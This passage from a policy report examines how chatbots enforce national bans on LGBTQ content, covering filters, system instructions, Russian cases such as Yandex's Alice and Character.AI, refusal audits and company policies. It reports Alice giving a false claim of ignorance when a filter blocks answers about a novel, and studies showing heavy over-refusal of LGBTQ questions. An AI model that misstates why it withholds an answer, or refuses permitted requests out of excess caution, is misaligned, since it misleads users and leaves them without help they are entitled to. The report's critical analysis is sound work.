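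| Country block | All business in that country | Hours | No service | Users lose every lawful use too |

### Deleting text before training

Language models learn from text, and a model that has never read about a novel can't describe it. For that reason T-invariant calls deleting material from the training text the most effective form of censorship. It is also the slowest to revise, because the model has to be retrained. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Latvian company Tilde used about 1.5 million processor-hours on 768 graphics chips, or roughly eighty days of continuous running, to train a mid-sized model for 34 European languages. By comparison, Russia's Supreme Court declared the "LGBT movement" extremist two weeks after the Justice Ministry asked it to.

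Tilde's work also shows how crude deletion can be. To keep Russian propaganda out of its model, the company sorted its Russian-language text into 200 topics and removed those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which made up about 5 per cent of the Russian documents. This method groups texts by shared words rather than attitude, so it probably removed a Russian teenager's account of coming out along with a television host's tirade against people like her. Tilde may therefore have treated Russian writing about LGBTQ people much as a Russian censor would have.

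Tilde did this only to its Russian text, but a multilingual model can often use what it learned in English to answer in Russian. A censor would therefore have to delete the subject from the training text in every language, which would remove that knowledge for users everywhere. T-invariant warns that a model with such a gap may fill it with plausible inventions. These could do great harm in answers about HIV, though little in plot summaries.

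### Training the model to hold back

After initial training, developers usually refine a model by having people mark its answers as good or bad and reinforcing the good ones. A company could tell these people to mark every friendly answer about a same-sex couple as bad.

A model trained to comply with a ban would probably still contain the banned information. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) followed the model OLMo-32B through three successive stages of post-training. The model's refusal rate on sensitive questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa rose from 9 to 19 to 36 per cent, but the answers it still gave did not become less accurate. The later training had taught it to withhold answers without damaging its knowledge. This fits T-invariant's observation that undesirable information can still appear in a model's answers after such training.

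A company can't easily limit a ban to one country once it has trained the ban into a model. If the same model serves everyone, a user in Toronto gets the refusal meant for users in Russia. The company could keep a separate version for each country with a ban, but it would have to retrain and retest that version whenever the law changed. For example, a company that had trained Hungary's 2021 restrictions into a model would now have to retrain it to remove them.

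Post-training can also teach a model to give approved answers instead of refusing, which some officials would prefer. In May 2024 former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev called Alice, the assistant made by the Russian company Yandex, a "terrible coward" for dodging questions about the seizure of Russian assets and about a Ukrainian nationalist, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024). Russia's new AI law requires any model with official "sovereign" status to conform to traditional values, according to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence*.

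### Instructions, filters and country blocks

A *system instruction* is text that the company places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The company might use it to tell the model not to portray same-sex relationships favourably to users in Russia. An employee can rewrite the instruction in an afternoon, and the company can apply it only to conversations from one country. The company can also use it to have the model give the legal reason for a refusal. The model has to interpret the instruction, which is a weakness because "favourably" is about as vague as the statute. One user might get a summary of a gay novelist's life while another gets a refusal because the summary mentions his happy marriage.

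An output filter can block banned content even after the model has generated it. T-invariant reports that most Russian models use one, because developers can adjust it quickly as the state adds names to its lists of banned people and organisations. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by the developers of state-owned Sberbank's chatbot, mentions a "censorship filter" in the interface that outside programmers use.

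Users can sometimes see a filter working. Researchers at Policy Genome, which audits what AI systems tell people about the war in Ukraine, filmed Alice refusing a question about the Bucha massacre. According to Respublica, Alice had first generated an accurate answer, so a later step in the system evidently blocked it.

Such controls can leave gaps, but a company can close them quickly. Meduza's *‘Commitment to providing facts without bias’* describes how Sberbank's chatbot, GigaChat, recommended news outlets that the Russian authorities had banned, including Meduza. A day after publishing its findings, the news site The Bell reported that GigaChat was recommending state news agencies instead. Sberbank could not have trained a new model from scratch in a day, so it presumably changed a filter or an instruction.

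The bluntest method is to block a whole country. T-invariant reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are already inaccessible from Russian network addresses. A block keeps a company from breaking the local ban and treats gay and straight users in that country alike, so it amounts to equal refusal on a national scale. It has the same drawback as equal refusal, because a student in Kazan loses help with her chemistry homework as well as the story about two princes. Yandex can't sensibly block Russia, its home market.

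### Alice and the novel it claims not to know

*Summer in a Pioneer Tie*, a novel about a same-sex romance at a Soviet summer camp, was a Russian bestseller in 2021 and 2022. It was published by Popcorn Books, one of the two imprints that the security forces raided in May 2025. T-invariant reports that a user who asks Alice about the novel will probably get a refusal, on the grounds that Alice doesn't "really know enough about it". If the user then asks whether a filter is preventing an answer, the reply avoids the question and implies that it is somehow improper.

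The claim of ignorance is almost certainly false. T-invariant reports that Alice sometimes begins a substantive answer about the novel before the filter stops it, and that retraining a model to forget a book that sold hundreds of thousands of copies would be prohibitively expensive. T-invariant is an outsider inferring this from Alice's behaviour, and Yandex may also have trained the model to hold back. Either way, Yandex has withheld an answer and given its users a different explanation.

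Suppose Alice replied instead, "Russian law prevents this service from discussing this book." The reader would learn no more about the plot. But like the fifteen-year-old who hears that the law blocks his answer, she would know to look elsewhere, and might ask her aunt in Riga. She would also learn what her country's law does, and could object to it.

The false excuse also makes Alice's honest answers less useful. Suppose a reader asks about a hundred novels. Alice knows too little about ten of them, and the filter blocks answers about another ten with the same sentence. Half of the twenty claims of ignorance are then false, and the reader can't tell which. If the filter's message cited the legal restriction instead, the reader could believe the ten remaining claims of ignorance.

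T-invariant expresses some sympathy for the developers, who apparently have little choice because the prohibitions change so quickly. The pace of change explains why Yandex would use a filter, but not why the filter would return this particular sentence, since a sentence about the law would be just as quick to install.

There are reasons for an AI system to answer a question about a banned book with a vague notice, such as "This service can't discuss this book," but they don't justify a false statement about what the system knows. Article 6.21 covers information that arouses interest in non-traditional relationships, so a lawyer could argue that telling a reader a book is forbidden advertises it. An explicit notice could also frighten a reader who realises that her account now contains a question about a banned subject.

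### What switches a restriction on

Unless a company wants to apply a national ban worldwide, it needs a signal that a particular conversation falls under the ban. Each signal includes some people the law doesn't cover and misses some it does.

| Trigger | Reaches by mistake | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Account country | A Russian who has moved to Berlin but not updated her account | A Canadian account holder visiting Moscow |
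| Network address | An employee in Helsinki whose company's connection runs through Moscow | An employee in Moscow whose company's connection runs through Helsinki |
| Language | Russian speakers in Riga, Tel Aviv or Toronto | An English speaker in Moscow |
| Topic alone | Everyone outside the country | People whose questions the filter doesn't recognise |

A topic trigger used alone applies the ban worldwide, so a company that wants to limit the ban to one country has to combine it with another trigger. Language is appealing because the company can detect it from the message alone, but a language trigger also affects speakers in other countries. The Russian parliament, for example, has no authority over most of the places where people speak Russian at home.

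Suppose Anna now lives in Berlin and wants a toast in Russian because Petra's grandmother speaks only Russian. A chatbot that applies the Russian ban whenever it is asked to write in Russian would refuse, though it would write the same toast in German, or a Russian toast for Anna and Peter. The company would be treating two otherwise identical requests differently in Germany, where equality law applies and the Russian ban doesn't. A German lawyer might also claim discrimination based on ethnic origin, which EU law prohibits in the supply of goods and services, because restricting Russian-language answers mostly affects people with roots in Russian-speaking countries.

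A model can learn to avoid topics in a particular language or script even if nobody designed it to. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that even Western models avoided topics banned in China when prompted in Simplified Chinese, but not in Traditional Chinese. The paper treats this as an indirect effect of censorship on the training text. People in Singapore also write in Simplified Chinese, so China's censorship can affect the answers they get.

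Zahraei and colleagues asked models how people in particular countries would answer survey questions. When prompted in Arabic, the models gave the same answer for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5 per cent of the questions, compared with 46.5 per cent in English. The Arabic prompts led the models to rely more on the language and less on the country named. If a company used Arabic examples to teach such a model one country's ban, the refusals could well spread to Arabic speakers elsewhere.

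### TikTok's hidden hashtags

TikTok used location and language to restrict LGBTQ content years before chatbots became popular. Ryan, Fritz and Impiombato (2020), in *TikTok and WeChat*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, recount The Guardian's September 2019 findings from leaked moderation rules. TikTok had banned LGBTQ content even in some countries where homosexuality had never been illegal. Its rules for Turkey covered same-sex couples holding hands, news about gay groups and the defence of gay rights. According to The Guardian, much of this went substantially further than Turkish law required.

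TikTok's moderators used to tag videos of two men kissing as "Islam Offence", which blocked them in certain regions. They later gave such content the blander label "Risk 3.4". The German outlet Netzpolitik, which uncovered the tags, reports in *Stop complaining about us! TikTok’s Criticism and Competition Guidelines* that TikTok confirmed using "Risks" markings and said it needed them to keep videos from breaking local laws in certain countries.

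In August 2020 the Australian researchers searched TikTok for the Russian hashtag meaning "gay" and got a blank page, although videos with that tag had more than 130 million views. They found that TikTok was suppressing LGBTQ hashtags in at least eight languages, including Russian, Arabic, Bosnian and Estonian, wherever the user lived. TikTok's code classified most of these hashtags the same way as terrorist groups, illicit substances and swear words. People who posted videos with the hashtags had no sign that others couldn't find the videos by searching.

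TikTok told the researchers that it had partially restricted some of the terms because of local laws and others because people mainly used them to look for pornography. It also admitted errors with some Arabic and English phrases, and said it had fixed them. Each explanation may be true of some hashtags, but local law can't explain why a Russian speaker in Germany found nothing. The pornography explanation also resembles the mistake of explicit-content filters that treat the word "gay" as a sign of sex.

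Ryan and colleagues think TikTok was probably overcomplying with Russia's propaganda law, which at the time protected only minors. Instagram still showed LGBTQ hashtags under the same law. The US State Department helped pay for the research, which may be a reason for caution about its broader claims of Chinese influence, but TikTok largely conceded in its reply that it had restricted the terms. The keyword list was incomplete as well as too broad. A more casual Arabic word for "gay" still worked, as did the Russian word for "lesbianism". These findings describe TikTok in 2019 and 2020, not its present rules.

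### What tests of chatbots have measured

Researchers have tested Russian chatbots mostly on politics. Noels and colleagues at Ghent University analysed 156,486 replies from 14 models to the request "Tell me about", followed by the name of a political figure. They used 2,371 names and the six official languages of the United Nations, and each model answered in the languages it supports. Overall, 3.3 per cent of the replies were refusals.

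YandexGPT and GigaChat refused very often when asked in Russian, as did YandexGPT in Spanish. Both models refused most often when the person they were asked about was born in Russia. The Ghent team concludes that the companies may have tailored their restrictions to a domestic audience. The study didn't ask about same-sex relationships. Its results show that Russian companies restrict political answers, but they are only indirect evidence about LGBTQ content.

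The study's method for finding the source of a refusal would also be useful for LGBTQ content. If many different questions produce the same reply word for word, a separate filter has probably inserted it. If the wording varies, the refusal more likely comes from the model's training. YandexGPT and GigaChat both produced stock replies. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, for example, YandexGPT answered that many websites had information on the topic and offered a link to Yandex's search engine. Replies that say the model has no information are harder to classify, because it may in fact have none about an obscure politician.

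The team also looked for omissions, which it defined as relevant facts that at least 80 per cent of the models mentioned and one model left out. A ban could work through such omissions without any refusals. For example, a chatbot might write a page about Tchaikovsky without mentioning that he loved men.

Policy Genome's January 2026 audit found nearly the opposite language pattern. Its founder, Samokhodskyi, tested six chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian on seven Russian narratives about the war, collecting 126 answers. European Leadership Network's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* reports that Alice refused 86 per cent of the questions in English, or six of seven, and none in Russian, where it endorsed Kremlin propaganda in the same share of its answers.

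Seven questions are too few to establish a precise rate. The two studies also tested different things, as the Ghent team asked open questions about people and Policy Genome asked about claims for which the Russian state has an official answer. Still, counting only Alice's refusals would have suggested that it was freer in Russian than in English. An audit of LGBTQ content would therefore have to check what the answers say, because a chatbot can answer a question and still call same-sex love a disease.

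Few published audits appear to have put LGBTQ questions to chatbots in several languages. In *Delving into Multilingual Ethical Bias*, Yu, Choi and Kim (2025) built questions from Human Rights Watch news on 17 topics, including LGBT rights, and put them to models in English, Korean, Chinese, Spanish, German and Hindi. The prompts deliberately asked for unacceptable answers, so a refusal was the better result. Models refused most often in Hindi, Chinese and Korean, and least often in German and Spanish. Asked how Mozambique should keep pregnant pupils in school, one model refused to give a harmful answer in English but wrote in Spanish that the school should expel them. The study doesn't show how often a model would refuse a harmless LGBTQ question.

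Zahraei and colleagues asked 26 models 864 survey questions in English and in Arabic, Persian or Turkish. The models refused LGBTQ questions more often than those on any other topic, at 42 per cent. Most of the models came from companies outside the region, and refusals increased during ordinary safety training, so caution is a better explanation than a national ban. The questions also asked for a position on a scale, and a model that won't rate how acceptable homosexuality is might still help with a related task, such as writing a toast. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions barely more often than harmless ones and answered the sensitive ones most accurately, which suggests that developers can avoid much of this caution.

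*Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examines stereotypes rather than refusals, and notes that existing evaluations are mostly in English. It can help a developer check whether a German model associates LGBTQ people with sin, but not whether a Russian setting withholds a story.

### A test that could tell a ban from caution

A tester could send matched pairs, such as the toasts for Anna and Petra and for Anna and Peter, from Moscow and Toronto in both Russian and English. For each of the four combinations, the tester would subtract the refusal rate for the opposite-sex version from the rate for the same-sex version:

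gap = refusals for the same-sex version − refusals for the opposite-sex version

The table shows what different causes would produce, with invented figures in percentage points.

| Cause | Russian, Moscow | English, Moscow | Russian, Toronto | English, Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution about all romance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Caution about LGBTQ topics everywhere | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Ban triggered by location | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
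| Ban triggered by language | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

Comparing versions within each language also largely controls for the possibility that a model is worse at Russian, since poor Russian should spoil both toasts about equally. The tester would also have to keep the original refusal rates, because a company that practised equal refusal in Russia would have a gap of zero there, just like a company with no ban. The refusal rates would distinguish the two, since the first company would refuse far more toasts in Moscow than in Toronto.

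The sample has to be large enough to rule out chance. If a chatbot refuses 30 of 100 same-sex requests and 10 of 100 opposite-sex ones, the gap is 20 points with a standard error of about 5.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A hundred replies to one prompt would show only how the chatbot handles that prompt. The tester should spread the requests over many pairs of prompts and send them all on the same day, because GigaChat's answers changed quickly.

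Article 6.21 also prohibits propaganda for childlessness, which provides another way to check whether a company is following Russian law. If its chatbot refuses to praise a childless marriage in Moscow but praises one in Toronto, the company probably is, since ordinary caution about LGBTQ topics wouldn't explain the difference. Kazakhstan's ban took effect in January 2026, so a difference in chatbot answers that appeared there that month and nowhere else would also point to the ban.

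To test a claim of ignorance, the tester could ask Alice about *Summer in a Pioneer Tie* and about several novels of similar age and sales that contain no same-sex couple. If Alice can summarise all the others, its claim not to know enough about this one becomes very hard to believe. When Alice does answer, people who don't know which version they are reading could mark whether each reply omits or disparages the relationship.

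The test would not show whether the law requires the refusals it finds, since a cautious company may block much more than a court would. It could also endanger the people who carry it out. Russia has punished deliberate searches for extremist material since September 2025, and T-invariant notes that the police can access the servers where companies such as Yandex and Sber keep users' chats. Testers should not ask volunteers in Moscow to send hundreds of these prompts from their own accounts. The companies could run the same test internally with the location set to Russia, without involving any users.

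## What AI providers have done in different markets

Outsiders learn how AI providers handle bans on LGBTQ content mostly from court rulings, news reports and the companies' own policies. The rulings and policies show what a state has punished and what a company intends, but not what a chatbot writes when a mother in Moscow or Dubai asks for a story about two princes in love.

### The Character.AI case

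Kommersant's *Суд в Москве оштрафовал разработчика чат-бота за пропаганду наркотиков* describes Character.AI as an app whose users chat with characters modelled on real or invented people. RIA Novosti's *На разработчика Character.AI составили протокол о пропаганде ЛГБТ* (2026) reports that on 16 March 2026 Moscow's Tagansky court registered a charge of LGBT propaganda among minors against the app's developer, Character Technologies. The charge carried a fine of 2 to 5 million roubles. The company also faced a charge of failing to remove information as Russian law required, which carried a fine of 800,000 to 4 million roubles. A court had already fined it 3.5 million roubles for that kind of offence on 10 March.

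The Tagansky court in Moscow announced its decision to fine Character.ai on 21 April. Interfax reported a total of 7.5 million roubles for propaganda through the mass media or the internet (part 4 of Article 6.21) and for breaking the rules on restricting access to banned information (part 2 of Article 13.41). m24.ru's *Суд в Москве оштрафовал ИИ-чат-бот Character.ai за пропаганду ЛГБТ*, citing the news agency TASS, divides the total into 4 million and 3.5 million but attributes both parts to propaganda. Interfax's version is more reliable because it names both articles and matches the charges RIA Novosti described a month earlier. The court probably imposed 4 million for propaganda and 3.5 million for the failure to remove information, since each sum falls within the range for that offence.

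It is less clear what the content was. News.ru reports only that information about pupils of "non-traditional sexual orientation" at some school had appeared in the chatbot. This could mean a character profile written by a user, which anyone could find and the company could delete, or a conversation the model generated for one person and nobody else saw.

If the court punished a stored profile, it treated Character.AI much as Russian courts have treated TikTok, as a platform that left users' material online. If it punished a generated answer, any company whose chatbot is available in Russia risks punishment each time the chatbot replies. The charge of failing to remove information suggests stored material, because a company can't take down an answer it has already given. But the two charges may have concerned different content, so although the case shows that Russia applies its propaganda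 law to foreign AI companies, it leaves unclear how far their liability extends.

The court later fined the company another 1.25 million roubles for drug propaganda, and Kommersant again could not establish why. The reported fines total 12.25 million roubles, about $160,000 at the April 2026 exchange rate. As with Apple, the sum is small enough for a technology company to pay without changing anything.

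### The defence that Russia's AI law left out

Two days after the court registered the propaganda charge, Russia's digital ministry published a draft law on AI for consultation until 15 April, according to KKMP's *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026). According to T-invariant, the draft would have made a developer liable for an illegal answer if it knew, or should have known, that its model could produce one. The developer would have escaped liability by showing that it had taken "exhaustive measures" to prevent the answer and had otherwise complied with the law.

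If a chatbot receives a million requests a year about same-sex couples and its filter misses one in 10,000, it still gives a hundred banned answers. The defence could have protected the company from a fine for each of them, which is why T-invariant thought that the development of public AI models in Russia would probably stop without such a provision. But the defence required "exhaustive" measures, and a prosecutor can always think of another one, such as blocking every request for a wedding toast. The safest way to qualify would therefore have been to block far too much. T-invariant expected Yandex and Sber to meet the requirement but doubted that small developers could afford to prove that they had.

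The defence did not become law. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed a much shorter text on 8 July 2026 after a presidential council on civil legislation criticised the original. According to the law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Duma dropped the liability provisions and a proposed ban on cross-border AI. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reports that legislators left these subjects to later regulations.

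AI companies therefore remain under the ordinary Code of Administrative Offences, under which a company is guilty only if it could have complied and failed to take every measure in its power. A developer could use this rule to make much the same argument as under the draft, but judges have shown little interest in such arguments in propaganda cases.

### How Russia plans to test a model's values

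President Vladimir Putin signed Russia's AI law in July 2026, as Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports, and most of it took effect on 1 September. It covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that AI models must fully conform to Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values".

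The legal requirement is narrower than his statement, because only two categories of model have to pass a check on values. A *sovereign* model is entirely Russian, while a *national* model comes from a Russian developer but may include foreign components under an open licence. BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026), citing the newspaper Vedomosti, describes the check as voluntary, with access to state support and public contracts for models that pass.

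The check may not stay voluntary in practice. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) explains that from 1 March 2027 the government may list cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. Existing systems that keep their data in Russia have until September 2032 to switch. If the list included state schools and clinics, a company that wanted to supply them would have to submit its model to the check.

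The government's draft rules for the check appeared on 27 November 2026. Kommersant's *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей* reports that a model would need a favourable finding from the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute for System Programming to gain either status. Developers would have to give the institute access to the model through its programming interface, with no limit on the number or content of its questions. According to CNews' *Минцифры предложило правила для развития ИИ в России* (2026), after the institute's review the ministry would send the application to the security services for approval, and a government commission would make the final decision.

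The ministry counts 1,490 developers who might be affected and estimates their combined costs at 498 million roubles over six years, or about 334,000 roubles each (56,000 a year). The average is misleading because the rules also require computing clusters comparable to a supercomputer, which few of the 1,490 can have. The paperwork would be cheap for a company the size of Yandex, but retraining a model that failed might be expensive.

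According to TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026), the institute would give the model test tasks and compare its answers with reference data, partly by using other AI models as judges. It would update and publish the tasks at most once a year. The effect on LGBTQ content depends on the reference answers. If the institute accepts a refusal when a user asks whether two women can make a good family, developers can pass with the filters they already have. If it expects the model to say that a family needs a man and a woman, developers will have to train the model to argue for the state's position.

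Russian officials seem to want more than refusals, as Medvedev's complaint about Alice suggested. Putin has said that a model trained on "foreign values" imperceptibly suggests them to people. But testers will have a lot of room to interpret the values they test for. The list in the March draft included a strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material, but also dignity, mercy, and human rights and freedoms. A toast to Anna and Petra could meet the standard for mercy and fail the one for family, so whoever writes the reference answers will decide which value takes priority.

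Publishing the tasks would at least let outsiders see which subjects the state considers important, but it would also let developers train models specifically to pass them. A model could learn approved answers to a few hundred published questions and still behave differently when a teenager asks the same question in his own words.

### Foreign models in Russia

Russia's new law does not prohibit foreign models. Thotahewage and Tarasenko say the government can restrict them only indirectly, by reserving certain uses for sovereign or national models. Russians still can't reach ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude directly, so they usually connect through virtual private networks (VPNs), which make them appear to be in another country.

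OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia when it launched the service in November 2022, shortly before Russia extended its ban on LGBTQ content to adults. The war in Ukraine, sanctions and security are more obvious reasons than the ban for American companies to stay out of Russia, so it would be a mistake to count ChatGPT's absence as a response to the ban.

People can get around the companies' location checks with a VPN. A student in Kazan whose connection appears to come from Amsterdam gets the Dutch version of the service, without Russian restrictions. Users of domestic assistants such as Alice, which Yandex filters for the Russian market, are the most likely to receive restricted answers.

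National models could unintentionally acquire restrictions from more than one country. Denuo notes that Russian businesses often build on open Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. A Chinese model given additional Russian training may still refuse some of the requests it was originally trained to refuse, unless the developer finds and removes those restrictions.

### ChatGPT in the United Arab Emirates

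OpenAI has considered a different approach in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where it already offers its service. On 6 February 2026, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, on a version of ChatGPT for the country (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). OpenAI officials told Semafor they were designing it for the government's use. Unnamed people familiar with the project said it would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might have content restrictions. One of them said the UAE hoped its output would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

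Ordinary users in the UAE were to keep the global ChatGPT. According to Albergotti, it works there much as it does elsewhere, except for content that Emirati law prohibits. For that content, OpenAI planned to adapt answers to local law and tell users when a restriction applied.

Albergotti uses LGBTQ content as a hypothetical example of the plan. If a country prohibited promoting such content, people who asked about gay rights might get a message that their request violated the country's law. He does not report that ChatGPT has shown anyone this message in the UAE, or that OpenAI has agreed to block questions about gay rights there. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* repeats his account without independent confirmation, so the two articles amount to one source.

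The hypothetical refusal message would be less frightening, and usually more accurate, if it said "The law prevents this service from answering" instead of "Your request violates the law." The second wording implies that the user has done something illegal, but most content bans punish people who spread the material, not people who ask about it.

In June 2022 The New York Times reported that Amazon, under pressure from the Emirati government, had restricted LGBTQ search terms on its UAE shopping site. Customers who searched for them got no results and no message explaining the restriction. A shopper could reasonably conclude that Amazon stocked no such products, just as a reader may conclude that Alice knows too little about a novel.

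OpenAI also has commercial reasons to satisfy the Emirati government. Albergotti reports that MGX, an Emirati investment company backed by G42, invested in OpenAI in October 2025, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was seeking a further $50 billion for which Abu Dhabi might be crucial. G42's chairman is the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser. These ties are a reason to want evidence beyond OpenAI's stated intentions, though they don't show that the company has traded away its users' access to information.

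### What OpenAI promises its users

On the day of Semafor's report, OpenAI published its localization policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). OpenAI promises that localization will not override the binding rules of the Model Spec in consumer products such as ChatGPT. Localization may change wording and style, but not the substance of an answer or the balance of its facts. The only pilot named in the policy was a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, where same-sex marriage is legal, so it would barely test the promise on LGBTQ content.

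The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec contains the same commitment, but there localization should never override any principle above the lowest level "except as it relates to legal compliance". The later post leaves this exception out of the commitment, though OpenAI acknowledges a few lines later that it may omit content because of legal requirements. If a legal ban leads ChatGPT to leave same-sex couples out of an account of marriage in Europe, that changes the substance of the answer. A reader who saw only the promise about facts would therefore think it stronger than it is.

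How much a government could obtain depends on how the Spec ranks its rules. The levels, from highest to lowest, are root, system, developer, user and guideline, and a higher-level rule overrides a lower-level one. The instruction to comply with local law is at the system level and is also subject to OpenAI's *red-line principles*, a short list of commitments that the company places above its other rules. The table applies this ranking to demands a government might make. The outcomes are inferred from the Spec's text, not from observed behaviour.

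| Government's demand | Rule that stands in the way | Level of that rule | Probable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't discuss same-sex marriage | No topic is off limits | Guideline | ChatGPT complies and gives a notice |
| Leave same-sex couples out of factual answers | Assume an objective point of view | User | ChatGPT complies and gives a notice |
| Don't tell gay teenagers how to prevent HIV | Access to safety-critical information | Red line for consumer products | ChatGPT should still answer |
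| Write that gay people are subhuman | No hateful content about protected groups | Root | ChatGPT refuses |
| Pick out the gay contacts on a confiscated phone | No help with persecution | Red line for all products | ChatGPT refuses |

Under OpenAI's rules, then, a state can't use local law to make ChatGPT insult LGBTQ people, but it may be able to make ChatGPT stop writing about them. The Spec describes refusing to discuss a polarising topic as "a form of agenda", yet it places the rule against such refusals at the level that is easiest to override.

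### Whether the red lines rule out a content ban

Two of OpenAI's red lines could be read as forbidding it to follow any LGBTQ content ban. The company says it will not let its models facilitate "persecution" or be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion", but it defines neither term in the list.

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, defines persecution as an intentional and severe deprivation of fundamental rights because of a group's identity. A policeman who uses a chatbot to find gay men for arrest could well meet that definition, but a company that withholds a bedtime story probably doesn't, because the deprivation isn't severe enough. OpenAI also treats persecution as a severe harm, listing it with genocide and torture among "critical and high severity harms."

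A better argument rests on exclusion. A filter that removes same-sex couples from every story in a country operates on a large scale, and the Court of Justice treated that kind of invisibility as a harm in the Hungarian case. A gay user in Dubai might fairly say that a service excludes him if it can describe everybody's marriage except his. But OpenAI mentions exclusion in a sentence about manipulation, human autonomy and participation in civic processes, where the word more naturally means keeping people out of public life than keeping characters out of fiction.

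The rest of the policy is also evidence against reading the red lines broadly. OpenAI has written rules for disclosing when it omits content because of local law, and these would have little purpose if the red lines already forbade it to follow such laws. It could still make an exception for LGBTQ content bans, but it has not announced one in either document. Until it does, it is safer to assume that the red lines would prevent OpenAI from helping with arrests but would allow it to withhold stories.

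Users have the best chance of getting an answer when they ask for health advice. Under the Spec, models operating within local law will still give safety-critical information where the red lines require it. Advice on condoms for the fifteen-year-old and his boyfriend should qualify, since an infection could seriously harm either of them. But OpenAI does not define "safety-critical", and a cautious lawyer might limit the term to emergencies such as an overdose.

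### The promise to disclose what is missing

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, when a model omits information for legal reasons, it must tell the user what type of information it left out and why, without revealing the information itself. For example, a person who asks for an overview of European family law might read that the answer leaves out same-sex marriage because of local legislation.

A notice that content was omitted is hard to design because a government might treat the notice itself as promotion. The Spec's paragraph on local law makes no exception for countries that also forbid the notice, so OpenAI would have to break its promise, break the law or leave the country. Notices also depend on someone recognising an omission, and there is no deleted passage to report if training has only made the model more likely to pair a prince with a princess.

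The protection is weaker outside OpenAI's own consumer products. OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow its principles on transparency and localization but doesn't require them to. For example, a travel company could build a chatbot on OpenAI's model and tell it never to mention gay bars. If the travel company presents this as an editorial choice rather than a legal requirement, the rule about legal omissions doesn't apply, and a tourist may never learn that the instruction exists.

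The Emirati government's version would have a similar gap in its protections. OpenAI's red lines on persecution, surveillance and exclusion apply to every deployment, including those it builds with governments, but its promises about objectivity and disclosure apply only to what it provides directly to consumers. A civil servant in Abu Dhabi might therefore receive an answer that follows the monarchy's line without being told so, although OpenAI promises such notice to consumers using the global ChatGPT.

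OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour. It lists several reasons why models fall short, including training that accidentally teaches the wrong behaviour and rules that generalise in unexpected ways. OpenAI also released a set of tests that covers as many of the Spec's rules as possible with a small number of examples. A few examples per rule can't reveal a modest difference between two groups, so a model could do well on such tests and still refuse Anna's toast more often than the matching one.

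### Rules at other American companies

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It lets businesses that build on Claude restrict what the model does, but they can't remove certain protections for users. Claude should always tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can seek help elsewhere. It should also refuse to take part in illegal discrimination against users based on protected characteristics.

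The minimum on disclosure is weaker than OpenAI's because a user may not learn the reason for a restriction, but it also covers restrictions that a business imposes for its own reasons. The rule on discrimination covers only illegal discrimination. If a company in Leeds told Claude to refuse toasts for same-sex couples, Claude should probably decline, since the refusal would break British law. In a country without such a law, the rule would not protect Anna. Like OpenAI's Spec, the constitution describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, so it is evidence of what the company has promised.

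Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars content made for pornography or sexual gratification, with exceptions for educational, scientific and artistic purposes. The rule applies to explicit content whatever the sex of the couple. In January 2025, Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct to let people on its social networks call others mentally ill because of their sexual orientation. That change covers what users may post and doesn't show how Meta's chatbot answers a gay teenager.

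The clearest example of an American company adapting an AI product to local law concerns sexual images. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked xAI's chatbot Grok after users had made sexualised pictures of real people with it. X, the social network that hosts Grok, announced that it would prevent users from generating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing wherever that was illegal. The restriction depends on the user's location and the content of the picture, and it protects people regardless of sex or sexual orientation. It shows that a company can vary an AI system's behaviour by country, but not how xAI would respond to a ban on portraying gay couples.

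### China, the Gulf and Malaysia

Chinese developers work under rules that require some answers and forbid others. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to uphold core socialist values and to prevent discrimination on a list of grounds that includes sex, age and health. The list is open-ended but does not name sexual orientation, much like the list in UNESCO's recommendation.

A 2024 technical standard required developers to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and to make sure that it refused at least 95 per cent of them. They also needed at least 500 questions that it should answer, including some about sex and health, and it could refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. The standard did not guarantee that any of these questions would concern gay people. The second test is unusual because it officially limits over-restriction. If a regulator included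 a question about safe sex, the test would come close to imposing a duty to answer, and such a duty can bring a ban into conflict with equal treatment.

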